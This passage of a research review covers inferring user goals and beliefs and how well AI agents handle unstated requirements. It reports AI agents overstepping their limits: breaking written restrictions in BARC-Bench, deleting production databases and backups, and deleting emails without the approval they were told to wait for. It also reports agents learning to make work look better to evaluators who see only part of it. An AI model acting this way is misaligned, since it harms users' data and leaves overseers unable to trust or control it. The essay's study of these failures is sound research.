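| To win the money | Calls, expecting to gain $80 | Folds |
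| To let Bob win | Folds | Calls, expecting to lose $80 |

Alice's decision to call fits two of the four combinations of goal and belief, and she wants opposite things in those two. She plans perfectly in both, so assuming that she is rational doesn't help us tell which is true. The same problem arises with the user who has two switches. Someone who presses left may want the safe state but be mistaken about the wiring, or may understand the wiring and want the unsafe state.

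Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this by splitting a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's biases, mental limits and false beliefs. An observer who knows the person's entire policy $\pi$ still knows only that $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function fits this equation, because some planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is. So even if users have a settled goal, an observer can't identify it from a complete record of their behaviour alone.

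Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Here, a natural measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations do very well:

- The person wants nothing at all, and the planner always outputs $\pi$.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they happen to do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
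- The person gets −1 for whatever they happen to do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the worst action.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce $\pi$, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that program, while a realistic one has to add many. For instance, it would have to specify how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine.

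Favouring simple explanations doesn't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. If the sign of the correct reward function is reversed, and the correct planner is changed to reverse it back before planning, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd and reversed explanations are about as simple as claimed, for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and support this with informal arguments.

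An observer therefore has to add assumptions that behaviour alone can't justify, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. An observer could assume that the person's beliefs are correct in some known situation. If Alice had seen Bob's cards and knew that hers were better, calling would suggest that she wanted the money. The observer could also look at how Alice decides. If she calculates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money, but if she reads Bob's manner and calls when he seems likely to win, she is trying to win him over. This requires knowing what each part of her reasoning represents, which is hard in a program and harder in a brain.

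Many methods assume that the person's beliefs are always correct. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together, then assumes that the person has perfect knowledge of the environment, which leaves only the goal and the state of the world to infer. That assumption may suit a person walking around a room they can see, but it rules out mistaken beliefs like the tea drinker's.

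### Treating mistakes as noise

Researchers call the usual model of people, as good choosers who make random errors, the Boltzmann model, or noisy rationality. The probability that a person with goal $\theta$ chooses option $c$ from a set of options $C$ is

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

where $r_\theta(c)$ is the reward the option brings under that goal. As in inverse reward design, $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the formula that reward models use to learn from comparisons between clips.

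The user who wants the safe state has the switches backwards, but the agent knows the wiring and assumes that the user does too. If the state a user wants is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and $\beta = 2$, the formula gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^2)$, or about 12%, that a user who wants the safe state presses left, and 88% for a user who wants the unsafe state. Each press of the left switch multiplies the odds that the user wants the unsafe state by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so three presses multiply them by about 400. Random errors would cancel out over many presses, but this user makes the same error every time, so more data makes the agent more confident in the wrong goal.

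Other errors in the model are harmless. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 88% of the time. An agent that assumes $\beta = 2$ infers that tea is worth 1 point more to them, and an agent that assumes $\beta = 1$ infers 2 points, but both agents serve tea.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, have tried to work out in general which errors matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out to describe every kind of error that each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derived exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen limit. They conclude that very mild departures can lead to very large errors.

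Having the right model of a person's irrationality seems to matter more than how irrational the person is. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), some biases made rewards easier to infer, provided the agent knew about them. Assuming Boltzmann choice regardless of the person's actual bias harmed inference far more than any difference between the biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off. An agent that assumes they saw both concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the other.

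### When a small error stays small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, but it first proves a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model of human behavior and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

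The proof gives the imaginary person a quirk at exactly the actions in the data. Suppose the agent has seen someone set a dial to 0.62. The person might be strongly drawn to a tiny interval around 0.62, but only if they have a goal the agent would never guess from that setting. The interval is so narrow that the person and the model hardly differ overall, yet the agent infers the wrong goal from the single observation. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist, which seems right.

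They then proved that the error stays under control if behaviour responds smoothly to the goal. Roughly, once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase must not make it attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under the formal version of this condition, with a constant $c$ that measures how strongly it holds,

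$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ is the true one, and $D$ is the average KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions. Halving $D$ halves the upper bound on the squared reward error. The condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks.

For a person with false beliefs about what actions do, $D$ is at most

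$$\frac{2|A| R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the probabilities the person believes and those the agent assumes they believe. This is reassuring about someone who slightly underestimates how slippery a floor is. It is no help with the two switches, because a user who has them backwards gives $\Delta_P$ its maximum value of 2. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula then multiplies that by 400. False beliefs of this kind are large errors in the model, and no theorem about small ones covers them.

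Hong and colleagues also tested their result on data from ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The agent had to infer one number, the position of the landing pad. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the player from near-perfect towards how these people played. They could build the better models because they had recordings of people whose goal they already knew.

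### Options the user never considered

The Boltzmann formula also depends on the set of options $C$, and an agent can be wrong about that too. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. An agent that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

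If the agent knew that the shopper had noticed only one pack, the sum in the formula would have a single term, so the probability would be 1 for every possible taste and the agent would learn nothing about the shopper's tastes from the purchase. This matters for users who have wrong beliefs about an agent. The greenhouse owner who asks for a watering can has not rejected the hose, and the tourist who plans to walk over the bridge has not rejected the metro.

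Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids with lava to an agent that had a wrong list of the routes they could have shown. The median loss was zero in every category of error they tested, but some errors caused large losses. Losses were largest when the best route was on the agent's list but not among the person's actual options, and each set also had routes that the other lacked. The maximum loss in this category was ten times that in the categories that differed from it in only one of these respects. In the extreme case, the agent mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and infers the opposite of what the person wants.

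In one experiment, a simulated person had a bias that real people might share. They considered only routes that ended at the goal square, because "goal" sounds like the end of a journey. The best of these routes was long and crossed lava. The agent wrongly assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it badly misjudged their preferences. It scored 0.67 less than an agent that knew which routes the person had considered, in a task where the goal was worth 2.

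Freedman and colleagues also proved that having the wrong list of options does no harm on average if the agent is as likely to mistake one list for another as the reverse, and the person would choose the same thing from both. Each loss from one mistake is then matched by an equal gain from the reverse mistake. The tourist fails the second condition if they would have taken the metro had they known about it. This condition usually fails when a false belief affects what someone does.

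### Learning beliefs when the goal is known

An agent can resolve the ambiguity by watching people pursue goals it already knows. If the experimenter tells a user to reach the safe state and the user presses left, the agent learns that the user believes left leads there. It can then interpret the user's later presses correctly. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) turned this into an algorithm in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*

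They assume that people choose by the Boltzmann model but evaluate actions with their own beliefs. The value a person puts on action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $T$ is what the person thinks the action will do and $V(s')$ is the value they put on the next state. Standard methods assume that $T$ is correct and look for the $R$ that best explains the person's actions. Reddy and colleagues start with tasks in which $R$ is known and look for $T$.

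Watching a person do one task is not enough to work out what they believe, even if the system knows their goal. If it has only watched someone walk to the kitchen, it can explain every step by supposing they believe any action takes them straight there. Watching several tasks with different known goals rules this explanation out. Assuming that the person's beliefs are fairly close to the truth also helps, unless their errors vary widely from place to place.

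In a simulated grid, Reddy and colleagues gave a user scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down, and had the user act as if the labels were correct. A standard method failed to learn the user's rewards. It succeeded when the researchers first learned the user's beliefs from tasks with known goals and then supplied those beliefs to the method. A method that tried to learn rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

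Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites serving as nine known tasks. A slower version of the game's physics best explained their play, as though they underestimated gravity. Each time a player pressed a key, an assistance program used this slower physics to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then took whatever action would bring it closest to that. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. With it, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

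This is good evidence that the program helped, but weaker evidence that it had found what the players believed. Someone who understands gravity perfectly but has slow reactions would play much like someone who thinks the game is slower than it is. Without help, the players on average slightly agreed that they intuitively understood the game's physics. The help also made the craft move 30% more slowly, and the study had no comparison group whose craft was only slowed down. Since every player was trying to land between the flags, the experiment did not test whether the program could discover what a real person wanted.

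The method would be harder to use in a kitchen. The learned physics had at most seven adjustable numbers, and only the game's speed made much difference. Reddy and colleagues also assume that users' beliefs don't change, but a user who sees the agent fail to climb a ladder will probably stop believing that it can.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who rate an agent's work can be wrong about what it has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball.

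In 2024, Lang and several colleagues modelled what such evaluators believe. They call a complete history of what the agent did a trajectory, $\xi$. An evaluator who sees only an observation $o$, such as a video from one angle, gives each trajectory a probability $b(\xi \mid o)$ and rates the observation by its expected value:

$$\text{rating}(o) = \sum_\xi b(\xi \mid o)\, G(\xi)$$

where $G(\xi)$ is what the trajectory is really worth to the evaluator. Standard training ignores this step and credits the rating to what the agent actually did. The agent can then learn to make its work look better than it is, or to waste effort on showing the evaluator how well it is doing.

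Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an evaluator watches from the front, thinks there is a 90% chance that the hand has the ball, and gives a rating of 0.9. If the hand was only hovering, standard training learns that hovering is worth 0.9. An agent that knows the evaluator's belief learns only that

$$0.9\,G(\text{grasp}) + 0.1\,G(\text{hover}) = 0.9$$

This equation holds if grasping is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0, but it also holds if grasping is worth 0 and hovering is worth 9. If a second video, taken from the side, clearly shows the hand hovering and the evaluator gives it 0, then hovering is worth 0, so grasping must be worth 1.

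Lang and Forré think it is unrealistic that people assign probabilities to whole trajectories. In their version, people notice features, such as whether code is valid or has a security hole. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is really present in a trajectory, let $\epsilon(o)$ list how strongly the evaluator believes each one to be present, and let $R$ list how much the evaluator values each feature. Then

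$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)\cdot R \qquad\qquad \text{rating}(o) = \epsilon(o)\cdot R$$

The agent is given $\lambda$, $\epsilon$ and the ratings, and must infer $G$. It can if every true list $\lambda(\xi)$ is a weighted sum of the believed lists $\epsilon(o)$. Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator complete when it meets this condition. If the model is not complete, several versions of $G$ may fit the ratings.

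Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented ratings.

| Program | What the evaluator notices | What it really contains | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Valid code | Valid code and a security hole | 2 |
| Second | Valid code and a security hole | Valid code and a security hole | −8 |

The agent can infer from the first rating that valid code is worth 2, and then from the second that a security hole is worth −10. It can therefore work out that the first program is really worth −8, although the evaluator liked it. If the evaluator had rated only the first program, the agent would have had no way to determine the value of a security hole and could have concluded that security holes were good. Evaluators can therefore miss some problems, as long as they sometimes catch each kind.

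### Using a language model to stand in for the evaluator

No developer has a list of everything an evaluator cares about and notices. Lang and Forré proved that a substitute model of the evaluator is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can. They propose to build one from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, such as a language model. Earlier research suggests that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of such a network's internal activations. If so, developers could use the activations in place of the things an evaluator cares about and notices, even if nobody can name those things.

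The developer would need two versions of the network. One reads the full trajectory and replaces $\lambda$. The other must interpret the observation as the evaluator does, including the evaluator's blind spots, and replaces $\epsilon$. The developer finds the weights that turn the second version's activations into the evaluator's ratings, then applies the same weights to the first version's activations.

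Lang and Forré suggest three ways to get the second version. When the evaluator understands everything they see but doesn't see everything, the developer can use the same network and show it only what the evaluator saw. In other tasks, the developer could instruct the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a copy from earlier in training that is about as capable as the evaluator.

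Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they ran no experiments. The instruction to think like an evaluator could easily fail. A network can write that a program looks fine while its activations still represent the security hole, and Lang and Forré cite evidence that a statement's truth can be read from activations even when the output is false. The weights would then link the hole to a good rating, which is the error the method was meant to prevent. The theory also assumes numerical ratings. Comparisons determine values only up to an unknown constant, and with ordinary network activations that constant can produce different errors for different trajectories.

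The agent's model of the world may also be inaccurate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how an inexact model of what actions do leads to errors in beliefs about the current state, then in the features of each trajectory, and finally in the reward learned from comparisons. This analysis is also theoretical, and it assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features.

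### Guessing the belief behind a request

Language models may already have some of the assumptions that people use to understand one another, since they learn from text full of people explaining what others want and why they are mistaken. *BASIS* (2026) tests whether models can find the false belief behind a request. In its example, a user sees a Python error about a missing module and asks for help reinstalling the package. The package is installed, but in a different environment from the one in use, so reinstalling it would not fix the error. In one task, the model must identify what the user believes. In a separate task, it must solve the problem from a prompt that doesn't mention beliefs, which shows whether it takes them into account unprompted.

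*MindHelper* (2026) sets a similar task for robots. David is looking for an apple in the wrong place. The robot should stay silent while his mistake does no harm, and fetch the apple from the refrigerator once the mistake stops him from finding it.

These cases are easier than Alice's because the goal is hardly in doubt. Nearly everyone who reinstalls a package wants their program to run, and David is plainly looking for the apple. When the goal is known, a system can infer the belief, as in Reddy's experiment. The goal is less clear in the rent story. An assistant told to pay at once could suppose that the user has forgotten about her electricity bill, or that she remembers it and would rather go overdrawn than upset her landlord.

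Wrongly guessing that a user is mistaken can be worse than taking their request literally. An agent that attributes an instruction to a mistake has a reason to ignore it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an agent that tried to serve a person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person whenever they acted irrationally. Their formal model does not represent a person's right to decide.

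### What remains untested on people

Most of the human evidence comes from a few people playing one video game. Freedman's demonstrators were simulated, and Lang and Forré's evaluators are purely mathematical. Researchers don't yet know whether people's false beliefs stay the same from one task to the next, whether their ratings resemble weighted sums of what they notice, or whether a language model can reproduce an evaluator's blind spots.

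A researcher could test this by extending the map experiments of Chakraborti and colleagues, who gave participants a wrong map. The researcher would also give each participant a secret goal, then have an agent infer both the goal and the false belief from the participant's instructions. Knowing both, the researcher could check whether the agent had mistaken one for the other.

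## How often do plain-language instructions leave out what the user wants?

Someone who gives an instruction in plain English doesn't have to put a number on a scuffed wall or work out how rewards add up over 200 steps, so if reward functions were the whole difficulty, people who use ordinary language should usually get what they want. Nobody has a good figure for how often they don't, because chat logs record what people wrote, not what they wanted. The closest figure comes from a study of coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, who attributed 15% of the episodes where a developer corrected the agent to an underspecified instruction. Most researchers instead list requirements, leave some out of the instruction, and see what the model does.

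### What models fill in unasked

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, chose three jobs that companies give to language models: explaining code, advising on trips and writing product descriptions. For each job they gathered 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. Some came from published prompts, and others from a language model that looked for possible failures or analysed actual ones. They kept only requirements that at least one of three annotators thought important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and automatic checks tested the answers against all 20.

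Models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the instructions left it out. Even so, in 41.1% of cases a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting, where nearly every reader wants the same thing, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as mentioning visas for a trip abroad.

Models also handled unstated requirements inconsistently across versions. Given the same prompts, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to give answers that were easy to skim. Across all the updates tested, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. A prompt can therefore seem complete only because one version of a model happens to meet the requirements it leaves out.

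Stating every requirement does not solve the problem either. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 averaged 79.7%. Some of the requirements conflicted, but the models also neglected many that did not. Yang and colleagues got better results from Llama by having an algorithm choose which requirements to state. This also shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

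These models are all old now, and current ones can probably follow longer lists. The requirements were also the researchers' idea of what a developer might want, so the 41.1% measures how well models guess plausible requirements, which may differ from what a particular user wants.

### What people write when the reader is an AI

Developers seem to be poor judges of what they need to state. When Yang and colleagues removed requirements from existing prompts, models still met 65.2% of them, so the developers had included many instructions the models didn't need.

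One possible reason is that the professionals who wrote specifications for Petridis and colleagues expected an AI system to take requests literally. They gave it criteria for judging each step of the work. They also assumed that a colleague already knew the field, but that the AI's broad knowledge might lead it to misread a specialised term. One participant felt the need to assemble specific background materials for it.

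The participants kept the colleague's version short because human attention is limited. They treated the AI's capacity to read as almost unlimited and gave it everything they had, and some imagined setting several agents to compete on the same job. Yang's results suggest that giving an AI so much detail can backfire, at least with older models, because a requirement in a long list is easier to neglect. Detailed steps also address only the mistakes the writer can imagine. The participants wanted an ideal AI collaborator to question the goal before starting and push back on unclear requests, beyond letting them brief it like a person.

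### Requirements that arrive in pieces

Many people start with a rough request and add the details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects LLMs' answers. They split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

In one example, a user gives an assistant a school maths problem over several messages. The first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. He therefore gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. An assistant that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours and then have to correct it.

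The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each of 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, they scored 39% lower on average than when they received it all at once. Rewording the instructions to split them accounted for little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original score.

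The models kept most of their ability, with their score in a good run (the 90th percentile) falling by only 16%. But the gap between good runs and bad ones (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause this. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier answers.

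In these failures, the simulated user had stated every requirement by the last message, but the model did not act on all of them. Repeating the full list at the end raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it got from the original instructions.

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss in accuracy had shrunk only to 33%, although some models lost just 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

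In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models get lost because communication between user and model breaks down, not because the models lack ability. A training experiment in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) supports this view. Small models learned from their own behaviour on complete instructions, with no stronger model as a teacher. They then reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance when the details were spread over several messages.

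Real users also change their minds, which Laban's simulated user never did. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) identifies a tendency in frontier models to treat something the user has mentioned as still in force when it no longer is, so a user who drops a requirement may get it anyway.

### Missing a boundary and ignoring one

A workplace agent can often look up what its user did not say. For *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated workplaces, each with hundreds of emails, documents and calendar entries, and wrote 110 ordinary requests that an agent could carry out in harmful ways. In one, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting with an employee about putting her on a formal improvement plan. The agent may book the meeting, but it should not put the reason on a calendar that the whole company can read.

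Each agent tried every task five times. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, avoided harm in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. For every task on which an agent did harm at least once, the researchers read one of the harmful attempts and classified what went wrong. Their categories can be combined as follows.

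| What went wrong | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not find the relevant record | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Had the facts but did not infer the boundary | 8 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| Found a written restriction and broke it | 15 | 28 | 37 | 41 |
| Stretched a permission too far | 6 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks with at least one harmful attempt | 30 | 69 | 84 | 100 |

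Agents almost always found the relevant record. The weakest agent failed to infer a boundary in 46 tasks and the strongest in 8, a larger drop than for written restrictions, which the weakest broke in 41 tasks and the strongest in 15. Half of GPT-6 Astra's failures came after it had opened a document that prohibited what it then did. Some of these may be failures of understanding, since an agent can read a restriction without realising that it applies to what it is about to do.

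The rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary office work, because Li and colleagues selected tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed about two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the attempts, and its judgments matched those of the majority of human reviewers 90% of the time.

In 19 of the tasks, the request itself conflicted with a boundary. For example, a user might ask the agent to send an update without realising that the update still needs somebody's approval. The request is clear, but the user is wrong about the situation, so an agent that understands the request can still do harm. GPT-6 Astra was consistently safe on 57.9% of these tasks and 75.8% of the rest, while Claude Fable 5.1 did about equally badly on both.

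The benchmark cannot show whether a real manager would have had the calendar in mind. One manager might assume the agent will be discreet, while another might have forgotten that the calendar is public. Both would write the same request, and the benchmark would score the agent by the same rules in either case.

### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

Progress has not been steady, though GPT-6 Astra's lead suggests that stronger models do better. On Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's phone tasks, GPT-4.1 met every unstated requirement in 18.5% of scenarios, GPT-5 in 44.9%, GPT-5.1 in 20.5% and GPT-5.2 in 33.7%. Letting models think for longer added at most 1.5 percentage points. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suspect that what a company emphasises in training matters more than general capability.

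*AM-Bench* compared five models on 48 tasks, each with one complete set of instructions and six incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth with incomplete ones. The scoring may partly explain this change in ranking, because an agent that stopped to ask a question got no reply and usually left the task unfinished.

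Success also depended on the harness, the software that supplies the model with context and runs its tools. Replacing one harness with another raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on incomplete instructions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tested instructions for managing software systems, also found that agents acted on the wrong target or beyond the intended scope across different models and harnesses.

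A more capable system cannot infer a rule without any clues to it. When *AM-Bench*'s instructions omitted a constraint altogether, none of the 2,880 runs both completed the task and obeyed the constraint.

### The deletion of a course platform

In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a live website and its database. The engineer Alexey Grigorev described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He had wanted to move a small site, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service. He planned to move the existing pages first, then the domain settings, and then to set up a new version at a separate address and switch over once it worked.

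Grigorev also ran the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, and wanted the two sites to share it. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude advised against this, but Grigorev thought separate setups were not worth the hassle or cost.

Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy networks, servers and databases from a written description. It lists the planned changes in one step and carries them out in a second, so that a person can check the list in between. In a passage included in the discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), Grigorev says that "instead of going through the plan manually" he let Claude Code run both steps.

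Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it ran a Terraform command that destroyed the live system, including two and a half years of course records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day.

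These accounts point mainly to a false belief about the state of the world. Grigorev wanted the duplicates gone, and the agent seems to have understood that, but its deletion affected something else. A clearer instruction might not have helped, because an agent trying to follow the rule "never delete the live system" can still delete it if it mistakes it for duplicates. Leaving out such a rule was also not clearly an oversight, since hardly anyone would think it needed saying.

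It is unclear from the accounts whether the agent had seen signs that the system was live and carried on anyway, like the agents that broke written restrictions in BARC-Bench. It is also unclear what Grigorev expected the command to do. A commenter in the discussion blamed him for not reading the plan. Reading it might well have prevented the loss, but that does not explain how the mistake arose.

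An agent's own explanation may not settle such questions. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then listed the safety rules it had broken. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent also attributed the deletion to guesses and a wrong assumption about which environment it was changing.

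An agent's admission that it broke a rule is weak evidence that it remembered the rule when it acted. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. The agent started deleting them, apparently because the rule had dropped out of its working memory as it compressed a very large inbox. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and had violated it. By then, it may have known about the rule only because her question mentioned it.

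### Whether conveying an objective takes real command of language

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argued that nobody can robustly align an agent without linguistic communication. LaCroix begins with delegation between people. A car owner cannot tell which repairs a car needs, so a mechanic can charge for unnecessary ones. If the owner knew everything the mechanic knew, the owner could write a contract that controlled the mechanic completely, even if the mechanic would still rather overcharge.

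LaCroix concludes that delegation problems are mainly problems of unequal information, and that aligning an AI system has the same structure. Alignment therefore requires a means of transferring information, and more complicated objectives require a richer means. LaCroix considers language necessary once the objective is complicated enough, because no other means is as rich.

LaCroix uses "language" to mean a system in which the meaning of an expression depends on its parts and on how they combine, where combining them involves more than simple overlap. "Cute dog" refers to whatever is both cute and a dog, and a fairly basic signalling system could express that. "Delete every file except those that Ana has not approved" requires more than overlap, because moving the "not" changes which files are deleted. A user can combine words from a limited vocabulary to state a requirement that nobody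 has stated before, which a fixed reward function does not allow.

Today's models largely meet this standard for single instructions. Even the models in Yang's study nearly always followed a requirement that stood alone. Today's models are less reliable over a conversation, where they must also recognise when a later message cancels an earlier one. Skilled language users also understand much that a speaker leaves unsaid, such as the need for discretion about an employee's performance. LaCroix's definition does not cover this skill, and most of the agents in BARC-Bench were weak at it.

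The claim that alignment is mainly a matter of information is harder to accept. A contract controls the mechanic because the mechanic wants to be paid. An agent that knowingly breaks a restriction already has the information. This does not refute LaCroix, who claims only that language is necessary for alignment, but it shows that much of the problem can remain even when an agent understands language well.

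Users also cannot include in an instruction what they do not know. If Grigorev did not know that the cleanup would reach his live site, he could not have warned the agent about it, however well it understood English.

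## Does asking the user recover the missing requirements?

Researchers disagree about why users leave requirements out, but they mostly agree that the agent should ask about them. Planning algorithms can choose their questions by comparing exact copies of the user's model and the agent's. A language model has to detect on its own that a requirement is missing, write a question that will elicit it, and act on the answer. Experiments have found problems at each of these steps.

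### Five hundred planning problems

In November 2026, Sikes and Sreedharan gave language models a version of the goal alignment problem that Mechergui and Sreedharan had posed for planners. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five domains: Blocksworld, Driverlog, Rovers, Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and Satellite (pointing satellites and taking images). The user had two to six goals, and the agent's version listed only some of them. In Blocksworld, for instance, the user might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the gripper, but the agent knew only the first of these goals.

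The researchers gave the user false beliefs by adding two to four random facts to the user's version of the starting state. They kept a problem only if these facts shortened the user's plan and the plan would fail in reality. They then gave the models the plan and both versions of the problem, without the missing goals, and asked them to name everything the user wanted. An answer was fully correct only if it contained every goal and nothing else.

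The first experiment tested four open models with about 24 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and none of them asked a question. This is weaker evidence of reluctance to ask than it sounds, because both versions of the prompt asked the model what it thought the goals could be and told it to mark its final answer. A model that replied with a question would not have followed these instructions.

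In the second experiment, the models had to ask questions before naming the goals. A fifth model, from DeepSeek, answered them as the user. Llama and Mistral failed to finish many problems in the first experiment, so the useful comparison is between Gemma and Qwen. The table gives the share of fully correct answers without and with questions.

| Domain | Gemma, first prompt | Gemma, second prompt | Qwen, first prompt | Qwen, second prompt |
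|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% → 42% | 11% → 47% | 19% → 27% | 18% → 28% |
| Childsnack | 20% → 18% | 17% → 22% | 24% → 13% | 20% → 11% |
| Driverlog | 31% → 32% | 16% → 30% | 39% → 31% | 33% → 36% |
| Rovers | 22% → 21% | 13% → 25% | 52% → 37% | 43% → 32% |
| Satellite | 4% → 8% | 1% → 10% | 12% → 11% | 1% → 11% |

Gemma's average over the five domains rose from 18% to 24% with the first prompt and from 12% to 27% with the second. Qwen's average, which started higher, fell from 29% to 24% with the first prompt and stayed near 23% with the second.

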